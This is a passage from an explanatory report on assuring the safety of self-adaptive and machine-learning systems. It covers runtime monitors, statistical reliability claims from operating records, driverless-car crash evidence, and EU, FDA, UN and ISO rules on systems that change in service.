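- in clear weather, 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.2;
- in fog, 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 4.

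The managing system can use the twentyfold increase directly, for instance by not parking cars in fog. But engineers have to estimate each barrier's success rate under every relevant condition. As Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe it, Denney and Pai's 2024 method updates such probabilities from counts collected during operation and recalculates the risk. This would show when an estimate made before deployment is no longer accurate.

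### When the monitor misses the same things

Monitoring helps most when the monitor works in the situations where the learned component fails, but in several of these experiments the two have a lot in common. The rover's oracle and its detector receive the same camera images. The aircraft's neural network and the decision trees that check it also share their camera images. A camera fault could mislead both the component and its monitor, and so could a kind of scene that is missing from both sets of training data.

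Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and tests with simulated weather show that the monitor overlooks one in five of these misses. (These numbers are also invented.) The vehicle then drives on without warning in 0.2% of encounters. But suppose that a quarter of the misses on real streets have causes that nobody simulated, such as unusual clothing or a reflection in a shop window, and that the monitor catches none of those. The share it overlooks rises to

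0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.40,

and the vehicle drives on without warning in 0.4% of encounters, twice as many as the tests suggested. More simulated rain would make the figure of one in five more precise, but would reveal nothing about the quarter.

One remedy is to build monitors that work differently from the component they watch. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing demonstration with several diverse monitors based on conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. Such monitors can check, for example, whether the aircraft is still on the runway. This makes shared failures less likely, though two different algorithms can still fail together if they use the same faulty sensor. Collins Aerospace also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backup systems that are easier to verify than the learned component.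 That seems feasible for detecting the edge of a runway, where a position sensor and a map may be enough. It is much harder for detecting pedestrians, because a monitor that reliably found the people a detector misses would itself be a better detector.

The response to a warning needs testing as well. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that good scores for a single model don't establish that the whole system fails safely in unforeseen conditions. Engineers can test part of this in a simulator by disabling the detector and its monitor together and checking whether anything else stops the vehicle. Estimating how often both fail together on real streets requires operating records.

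## What operating records can show about residual risk

Suppose a system has completed *n* independent uses without failing, all under similar conditions. An assessor can then claim that it fails with probability below *p* per use, with classical confidence

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that a system exactly at the limit would complete all *n* uses without failing. For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 uses, 95% confidence requires 29,956 uses without a failure, compared with about 23,000 for 90%. If the system fails once, the total needed for 95% confidence rises to about 47,400.

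A system has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing such a test. A system that fails on average once in 20,000 uses is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 uses without a failure.

Showing that the risk of a rare accident is low requires far longer records. In 2013, American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

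Successive miles on the same road are also hardly independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

### Adding what the engineers knew beforehand

The classical calculation does not use anything the engineers knew before the first mile was driven. A Bayesian calculation can, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over the failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a few statements about that distribution. It then calculates confidence using the least favourable distribution that fits them.

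In an example by Zhao and colleagues, engineers are 90% confident before road testing that their car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They might base this on a simple safety monitor that they have verified separately. They want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the car is no worse than human drivers. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% exactly at the engineers' target and the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to detect. After 69 million miles without a death, the two possibilities have these weights:

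- the car meets the target: 0.9 × 0.9925 = 0.893;
- the car is slightly worse than human drivers: 0.1 × 0.471 = 0.047.

The second factor in each line is the chance of driving 69 million miles without a death at that rate. Confidence in the claim is 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) = 0.95, which takes a quarter of the miles in the RAND calculation.

Most of that saving comes from the engineers' initial 90% confidence. If they had been only 10% confident, they would have needed 476 million miles. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) cite the early Space Shuttle software as a warning, because it had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly despite expensive development.

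By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to nearly 1.6 billion. Under the least favourable distribution, a car that meets the target now has the lowest death rate the example allows, one in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the target. If the engineers could justify a lowest rate of one in 10¹² miles, about 920 million miles would be enough. This lowest rate makes almost no difference while the record has no deaths, so an assessor might easily choose it carelessly.

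### How fast a fleet can grow

A developer about to expand a fleet may care more about whether the next year will pass without an accident than about the exact accident rate. Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the chance of any accident stays below a chosen limit. If a developer is 92% sure that the self-driving functions contain no dangerous design fault, then after any period without an accident, the developer can be at least 95% confident that about five times as much further operation will also be accident-free.

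If five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident, they accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation. The same five vehicles would take ten years to reach that limit, but if a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will reach it in about ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the fleet will take more than 15 months. The developer can therefore control the risk by choosing how fast to expand the fleet.

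*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets the certification of airliners in a similar way. Flight tests might cover only 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. The tests can't support a claim about all those flights, but they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet. Experience from those six months then supports a claim about the next six.

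The method suits simple machines on closed sites, such as a heavy truck in a mine. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be 92% sure that a car for public roads has no dangerous faults. A single accident also invalidates the argument, because it shows that the system has a fault.

### When the system changes

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The software in its inertial reference units, which track the rocket's position and motion, came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The official inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the software had failed while converting a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the number could not get that large on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster,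 so the conversion failed. The main and backup units both shut down because they ran the same software.

The Ariane 4 record was accurate, but none of those flights had tested the assumption. More Ariane 4 flights would have raised the calculated confidence without revealing the problem. Comparing the largest values recorded on Ariane 4 with those expected on Ariane 5 could have revealed it. Logs are therefore more useful if they show how close a system comes to its assumed limits as well as whether it fails.

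An old record therefore counts for a new version, or for new conditions, only if the safety case argues that the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues include the strength of that argument in the calculation. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the engineers want to make the same claim about an updated version:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
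|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch because the calculation starts with 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict target, but assumes no such confidence in the new one. Engineers in that position would do better to argue directly that the new version meets the target.

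A very long record for the old version can also increase the number of new miles needed. With 99% confidence that the update did no harm, one billion old miles make new ones unnecessary, but the same formula would require about 59 million new miles after 20 billion old ones. In the least favourable case, the 1% doubt is that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is worse, and such a long record makes a nearly perfect old version more believable.

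*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that it isn't safe to reuse beliefs about an old program for a new version, even if the new version is certain to be better. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the old program never fails, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 100 uses. If the assessor applies these beliefs to the new program and it runs 1,000 times without a failure, the probability that its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher drops to about 5 in a million. But the improvement may only have reduced the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. A program with that rate has a 14% chance of surviving the test, which leaves a probability of about 1.5%. This is higher because the improved program fails less often, so its remaining faults are harder to find.

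Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply CBI to a change in conditions, where a car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. The share of difficult driving situations falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter situations without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The calculation is rigorous, but inferring 90% confidence from the smaller share of difficult situations is a judgement. Less rain may not help much if the low evening sun blinds the camera. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

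Frequent changes make all these arguments harder. If engineers are 99% confident that each of 50 changes did no harm, and their errors are independent, they can be only about 60% confident that none of the 50 caused harm. A managing system that changes a neural network every hour would make 50 changes in just over two days.

### Indicators that can contradict the safety case

Operators rely on safety performance indicators (SPIs) because they can't wait for deaths to show that a claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators, such as near misses or late detections, are meant to give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

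Suppose a safety case claims that, at most once every 10,000 miles on average, a car brakes hard for an obstacle it noticed late. The operator would then expect no more than about ten such events in 100,000 miles, and might question the claim if there were more than 15. If the true rate is exactly at the claimed limit, the count will exceed 15 by chance about 5% of the time, and if the rate is twice the limit, it will do so about 84% of the time. Running the same test on deaths, with the rate for human drivers as the limit, would take more than 900 million miles.

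An assurance case that uses a leading indicator also needs to argue that the indicator is related to harm. Test fleets in California and elsewhere have long counted disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these counts useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims. The count could fall because the software has improved, the cars have moved to easier streets, or the drivers have become less attentive.

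*From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) derives safety performance indicators (SPIs) from the doubts in the safety case. Experts rate how far they accept each lowest-level claim and how much information they have about it. Reviewers then raise and try to answer defeaters for every claim whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen limit. If only data from the road could settle a doubt, the engineers define an SPI for it.

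One example is a function that steers a car through roadworks. The experts had little information about the claim that the variables controlling the car's steering and speed were well defined. Answering one of the defeaters required two safety performance indicators (SPIs), one for the upper limit of these variables and one for the lower limit.

This gives engineers a reason for each measurement. But the filter uses only uncertainty, which in this method is one minus the experts' confidence in their own rating, so a claim that the experts firmly reject would have low uncertainty and pass.

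When an SPI crosses its threshold, the operator has evidence against a claim and has to reopen it to find out whether the cause is chance, a faulty measurement or a real change. Meanwhile, the operator has to show that the other evidence is sufficient or restrict the vehicles to conditions where it is. For example, if late detections exceed the threshold only at night, the fleet could stop driving at night until engineers find the cause. Raising the threshold is legitimate only if a new argument supports the higher value.

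The quality of the log limits what operating records can show about residual risk. A safety monitor fails both when it brakes unnecessarily and when it misses a danger, but the consequences are very different. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that a log that records failures without their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

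Classifying the failures is difficult too. If the monitor lets the car continue, later events usually show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise to tell whether the braking prevented a collision. For a self-adaptive system, the log also has to include the configuration in use so that analysts can tell which configuration the record supports.

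### The record of driverless cars

The largest public record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

In 2023, Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the company's approach to its safety case, though the paper does not present the safety case itself. Waymo aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk, which requires arguing that the cars meet the company's acceptance criteria and that those criteria are sufficient. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, observe that manufacturers' public safety reports often leave the line of argument implicit. Aurora, another developer, has published a diagram of its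 argument but not the evidence for its claims. Outsiders can therefore examine the crash record much more closely than the reasoning behind a release.

Several studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers:

| Miles driven | Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
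| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% |

The crash figures come from Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who adjusted the human figures for differences such as road type. The 95% confidence interval for the last row is 87% to 99%. The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have driver-assistance features, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

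*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check that doesn't depend on mileage. It uses federal crash reports from every company that files them to compare the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results agree with Kusano and colleagues' findings on intersections and single-vehicle crashes. This method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

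Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar places. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. A fleet as deadly as American traffic in 2013 would have about an 11% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. Deaths may also have different causes from injuries, so an 80% reduction in injuries doesn't imply the same reduction in deaths.

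The record also covers a series of software versions, because engineers keep updating the cars. To apply it to the current version, the company needs an argument that the latest update did not make the cars less safe, and this argument is mostly not public.

*A Case Study of Continuous Assurance Argument for Level 4 Automated Driving* (Kodama, Matsuno and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to maintain an assurance argument for a car that drives itself within a defined operational domain and doesn't rely on a person to take over. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, point out that existing hand-built safety cases for automated driving don't cover cars that take spoken or written instructions from passengers. Such a car might reverse on request without checking what is behind it. Millions of miles driven by cars that don't take instructions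 would provide no evidence about this hazard.

There is little public evidence about systems that retrain themselves in service. Driverless taxis adapt to traffic from moment to moment, but engineers decide when to change the learned components and test them before release. A useful record for a self-retraining system would have to link every accident and near miss to the version that was running. It would also have to include the versions that the automatic check rejected, since a check that has never rejected anything may be unable to detect a bad version.

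## What laws and standards require of systems that change

Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before a system goes into use, and so before most of its operating records exist. Someone may have to decide again when the system changes. Laws and technical standards determine who decides and by what test. Their drafters were mostly thinking of updates made by people, so applying these laws and standards to a system that changes itself takes some interpretation.

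### Judging residual risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires risk management for these systems to bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

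The article doesn't define "acceptable" or say who decides what is acceptable. In practice the provider usually decides, because for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act it carries out its own conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the similar test in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and recommended judging acceptability by what is reasonable and by costs and benefits, with more guidance from regulators. The final list of measures refers to technical feasibility but not to cost.

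These duties don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Cars are largely exempt because the EU approves vehicles under separate rules.

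### Changes agreed in advance

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change to a system that keeps learning in use doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, published by the European Commission, adds that the initial assessment must have covered the change.

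That condition is hard to apply to a neural network that retrains itself, because its later versions don't exist at the initial assessment. On the most workable reading, the assessment has to cover the learning procedure, its limits and the check that each new version must pass, as a safety case for Type III adaptation does. A recital explains a law but doesn't add duties to it, so a provider could argue for a looser reading.

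The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out the same idea in more detail for medical devices. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which asks for permission to make certain changes later. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). As StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains, a plan has three parts:

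- a description of the changes;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated the limits of such a plan with a hypothetical device that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their signals suggest that they are becoming unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more unstable patients. If a retrained version achieves this under the agreed protocol, the manufacturer can release it without another review. If that version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new review, because the plan didn't include it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) likewise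 notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

A plan also has to specify what each new version is compared with. Suppose the device detects 90% of unstable patients, and the protocol allows each update to detect one percentage point less than the previous version. Ten updates could then reduce detection to 80%, even though each one passed. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this.

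Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to change over time. Under the guidance, a plan may include changes that software makes automatically, and these may differ between hospitals. The FDA would then approve the procedure and its pass marks without seeing each version.

### The rules for automated driving

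In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted new rules on automated driving in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, where each country decides how much of it to put into its own law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will enter into force after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. If it does enter into force, it will not bind countries that object or postpone applying it.

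Both texts give more weight to the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than to strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN documents on vehicle rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the January draft of the global regulation requires the manufacturer to submit a safety case showing that any residual risk is below the threshold of "unreasonable risk", but sets no numerical limit. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. UN News (2026) lists the same main duties in its account of the adopted rules, including audits of the manufacturer's safety management.

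According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that must be specific and objective. The road safety agency NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases.

According to a UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems in cars don't learn gradually on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which engineers have to validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), provide for an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. If a network altered itself every hour, an inspector could no longer use that number to identify which network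 was controlling the vehicle.

The rules may loosen. The topics GlobalAutoRegs lists for a second phase of UN work include "software parameter adaptation", "system updates and thresholds" and driving by a single AI model, and draft proposals are due by January 2029.

Some requirements also address changes in a system's surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, requires a process for assessing planned changes to the operational domain, such as a new ramp in a car park. It also lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year for these cars, in return for extra requirements. They may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything that crosses or stands in their path.

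### Two technical standards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a red kerb. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the design, and they search for unknown hazardous scenarios through road tests, simulation and analysis. They must then argue that the two kinds together pose no unreasonable risk.

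An adaptation can invalidate this sorting, because a scenario that was harmless with the old configuration may be hazardous with the new one, and the engineers may not know it. For a self-adaptive system, engineers therefore have to sort the scenarios for every configuration the managing system can select, or show why the results carry over from one configuration to another.

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous product, independent assessment, and safety performance indicators that show whether the claims still hold in use. It sets no minimum level of safety for the product. Because the case has to stay valid for the product's whole life, a change to the product or its surroundings means reviewing the affected claims. That suits self-adaptive systems better than a certificate issued once, but UL 4600 is voluntary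 unless a law or contract requires it.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented research to the UN group on how closely such indicators relate to harm, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The data came from human drivers, so a manufacturer would still have to show that the indicator also works for a driverless car.

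### Four tests applied to one fleet

These texts use different tests for acceptable risk. The AI Act requires that someone judge the risk acceptable. ISO 21448 and the UN rules require the absence of unreasonable risk. The ISO vehicle standards define unreasonable risk as risk that society considers unacceptable in the context. Under the EU's driverless-vehicle rules, risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

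Under the UN rules, the system must also perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is stricter than requiring it to beat the average driver, because the average includes drunk and tired drivers.

British workplace safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case, this has meant that an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

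Suppose a fleet of driverless shuttles seriously injures 10 passengers and 20 cyclists a year. All the numbers here are invented. Ordinary drivers on the same routes would injure 30 passengers and 10 cyclists, and careful drivers would injure 25 people in total. An extra side sensor would cost €1 million a year and prevent 10 of the injuries to cyclists.

| Test | Relevant comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
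| EU driving rules: no more risk than manual driving | 30 injuries against 40 | Pass |
| UN rules: at least as good as a careful driver | 30 injuries against 25 | Fail |
| As low as reasonably practicable | €100,000 for each injury prevented | Fail until the sensor is fitted |
| AI Act: each hazard acceptable | 20 injured cyclists against 10 | Depends on the judge |

The EU driving rules compare overall risk, so fewer injured passengers can offset more injured cyclists. Article 9 also requires each hazard to be assessed separately, which makes that trade harder to defend. With the sensor, the shuttles would injure 20 people a year, 10 of them cyclists, and would probably pass all four tests.

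The UN result is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers explain how they apply the concept of a careful driver, and no method is presumed better than the others. Instead of counting injuries, a manufacturer could compare the shuttle's behaviour with a model driver's in chosen situations, and might reach a different answer.

### Which adaptations the rules allow

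None of these laws uses Diemert and Weber's four types of adaptation, so the following table is an interpretation.

| Type | EU AI Act | FDA | UN driving rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no effect on safety-critical functions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| I and II: a fixed set of options, checked before release | Allowed as part of the assessed system | Allowed as part of the authorised device | Allowed as part of the safety case |
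| III: new options, checked during use | Allowed if determined in advance | Allowed within an authorised plan | Retraining makes a new version that needs assessment |

All three sets of rules allow the system to assess its *conditions*, as a managing system does before a Type II adaptation. A self-parking car does something similar when its software checks that the conditions for activation are met.

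No rule accepts a *new option* merely because the system judged it safe. The AI Act and the FDA's guidance come closest, since under them a system could install a version that no person has looked at. But people must set the limits and the procedure beforehand, and the provider or manufacturer remains responsible for the result. The water heater that retrains its controller every hour might qualify if a plan fixed the target temperature, the simulated tests, the pass mark and the fallback. Under the UN approach, every hourly version would need its own assessment, which is impossible in practice.

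### What fixed limits cost

The main argument for fixing limits in advance is that someone other than the system can examine them before anyone is exposed to the risk. An outside assessor might notice an error in the simulator the system uses to check new controllers. Fixed limits also keep the number of possible configurations small enough for an operating record to provide evidence about them, and make it easier to establish who approved what after an accident.

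The argument against requiring permission before a system adapts is that people can be hurt during the wait. A delivery robot that has learned to recognise red kerbs is safer if it can use what it has learned immediately. If a cheap adaptation would prevent injuries, the British test even seems to require it.

Which argument is stronger depends partly on how fast the operator notices a bad change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical update to a fleet prevents 10 injuries a year, but one update in 20 is bad and causes 120 a year until the operator withdraws it. A three-month review that catches every bad update leads to about 2.4 extra injuries per update, because it delays the good ones. Without the review, bad updates cause an average of 0.5 injuries per update released if the operator notices and withdraws them after one month, and 3 if it takes six months. Immediate release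 is therefore better only when monitoring is fast, and monitoring for rare, severe accidents is nearly always slow.

A plan agreed in advance avoids much of this delay, but only for improvements that somebody foresaw. The Netherlands suggested another option in October 2026, in a proposal to the UN's working group on AI. Authorities would check how a manufacturer manages its data, model development, testing and changes, which would avoid "re-approval of model updates", according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. Updates could then reach vehicles sooner, but the authority would rely on the manufacturer's own tests to catch a bad update.

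## How engineers and software tools build and check the cases

Standards often require a safety case without explaining how to tell whether its argument is convincing. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 people who had worked on real cases how they judge this.

### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber emailed 29 people from their professional networks to request interviews. Of these, 25 replied and 19 took part. The participants had worked in assurance for 16 years on average. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them, most often for cars or defence. One interviewer asked everyone the same main questions, including how they assess confidence in a case, what they do with the result and what stops them from doing more. Two analysts separately labelled the topics in each transcript, then discussed their differences.

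| Way of gaining confidence | Participants who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists, often based on a standard | 9 |
| Checking each reasoning step in turn | 5 |
| A numerical method on a real system | 2 |

One participant's company had written safety cases for several releases of its product before it looked for defeaters. It then found about 25 new problems, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. Other participants also found defeaters useful, but they didn't know when to stop looking, or whether to leave the answered ones in the finished case, where an outsider might mistake them for open problems.

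Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only one participant's opinion was clearly positive. Most of the critics knew of the methods but had never used one on a real system. Like Graydon and Holloway, they doubted that the numbers were right, and some thought that a baseless number was worse than none because managers might trust it. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident that nobody would get hurt, and then having to prove that figure.

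These methods also take a lot of work. One that uses Dempster-Shafer theory needs four numbers for each element at the bottom of the argument and at least three for each element above. A large industrial case has around 500 elements, so engineers would have to choose and defend more than 1,500 numbers. The participant who liked numerical methods had used a Bayesian one and found that experts gave more useful answers when they could correct a rough starting figure.

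Extra work was the most common barrier to assessing confidence by any method (13 participants), followed by a lack of usable guidance (12) and difficulty interpreting numerical results (10). Seven cited safety culture as a barrier, since an honest assessment may reveal problems that there is no budget to address. Only six said they had used the results to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers and others.

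The study used a convenience sample, and Diemert also does research on defeaters, so people who use them are probably overrepresented. The counts also cover only what came up in conversation. The study is good evidence of what experienced people do and why, but it doesn't show that 63% of the profession uses defeaters, even though 12 of the 19 participants did.

### What builders and researchers of self-adaptive systems say

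Those interviews covered assurance cases for all kinds of systems. In *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) invited 355 software practitioners to answer a survey about self-adaptation. They received 184 valid responses, 100 of them from people who had worked with self-adaptive systems. The most common adaptation was automatic scaling, such as adding servers when traffic rises.

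Ninety-one people explained how they make sure they can trust self-adaptive systems. Extensive testing came up 58 times, monitoring with alerts 27 times and human supervision 22 times. Verification came up three times, and one of those answers meant checks by people. Assurance cases are not among the categories of answers, which is understandable for systems whose failures have only minor consequences, such as a slow website.

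Researchers answered a similar question very differently. In the first stage of the survey reported in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021), 32 of 54 researchers described how they show that a system meets its requirements under uncertainty. Twelve used formal methods, such as proofs, and two used testing. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and researchers mostly build prototypes, but methods common in the literature seem to be rare in products.

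The second survey asked whether a self-adaptive system can deal with changes that nobody anticipated. Thirty-six of the 51 researchers thought it can, at least to some extent. The other 15 mostly argued that a system can't monitor a change that nobody thought of, or can't respond to one it wasn't built for. The more optimistic researchers suggested watching for indirect signs, such as a parameter that drifts or a model whose predictions stop matching observations.

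In nine answers, respondents proposed adapting the system's existing responses, for instance by searching for plans similar to the known ones. In four, they proposed generating new responses, without a clear method, and in three they proposed falling back on a default safe action. The default is the least popular idea but the easiest to defend in a safety case, because engineers can examine it beforehand. The system must still detect that something is wrong before it can use the default. When asked what makes uncertainty hard to handle in safety-critical systems, 44 of the 51 respondents chose the difficulty of providing assurances.

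Practitioners gave Weyns and colleagues some answers relevant to the question about unanticipated change, although the researchers didn't ask it. One system switches to an emergency mode when a value crosses a hard-coded limit, and another automatically undoes a change if there is a problem. One respondent relied on human supervision "until confident", and another described a system as "fully-automated till first incident". A third said the user defines every action in advance, "so there is never a surprise", which resembles a Type I adaptation.

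### Building a case from a pattern

Engineers seldom have to invent the whole argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes templates, which lay out a complete case, from patterns, which are reusable pieces of argument for recurring problems. In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS, a well-known set of patterns for learned components. Its six stages are defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a GSN pattern with blanks and a list of the evidence that should fill them.

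Suppose the makers of the delivery robot want to use AMLAS for its pedestrian detector. They start from a hazard analysis, done with STPA for example, which found that the robot could hit someone the detector misses. From this hazard they derive the requirement that the detector report pedestrians before they come closer than 3 metres. They fill in the pattern's blanks with the component, the requirement and the operational domain. The pattern then requires claims they might have forgotten, for example that the training data cover the relevant streets and weather, and that the test data are independent of the training data.

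Next, the engineers attach the evidence, which includes a report on the data, the test results and a record of the version they installed. Finally, a reviewer who didn't write the case checks it. The reviewer has to examine the work behind each entry in the form, because a careless entry looks the same as one based on months of work.

AMLAS is for models that engineers train before deployment. If the managing system retrains the detector on the street, which is a Type III adaptation, the evidence about data, training and verification covers only the first version. Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for AI systems that keep changing. They also point out that the owner of an application often relies on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice.

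### Tracing a change through the argument

In most assurance cases today, the argument is a diagram and the evidence is in separate documents. When something changes, a person has to work out which claims it affects. Several research groups have tried to automate part of this work by storing the argument in a form that software can query.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common data format from the Object Management Group, an industry standards body. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) explain version 2.0, which they helped to write, in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*. GSN only refers to evidence in words, but SACM can link to the document or model itself, so software can detect when the evidence changes. SACM also lets engineers define terms once and reuse them throughout the argument, and write claims in a formal language as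 well as in English. At the time, SACM had no graphical notation of its own, so Wei and colleagues recommended drawing the argument in GSN and converting it to SACM.

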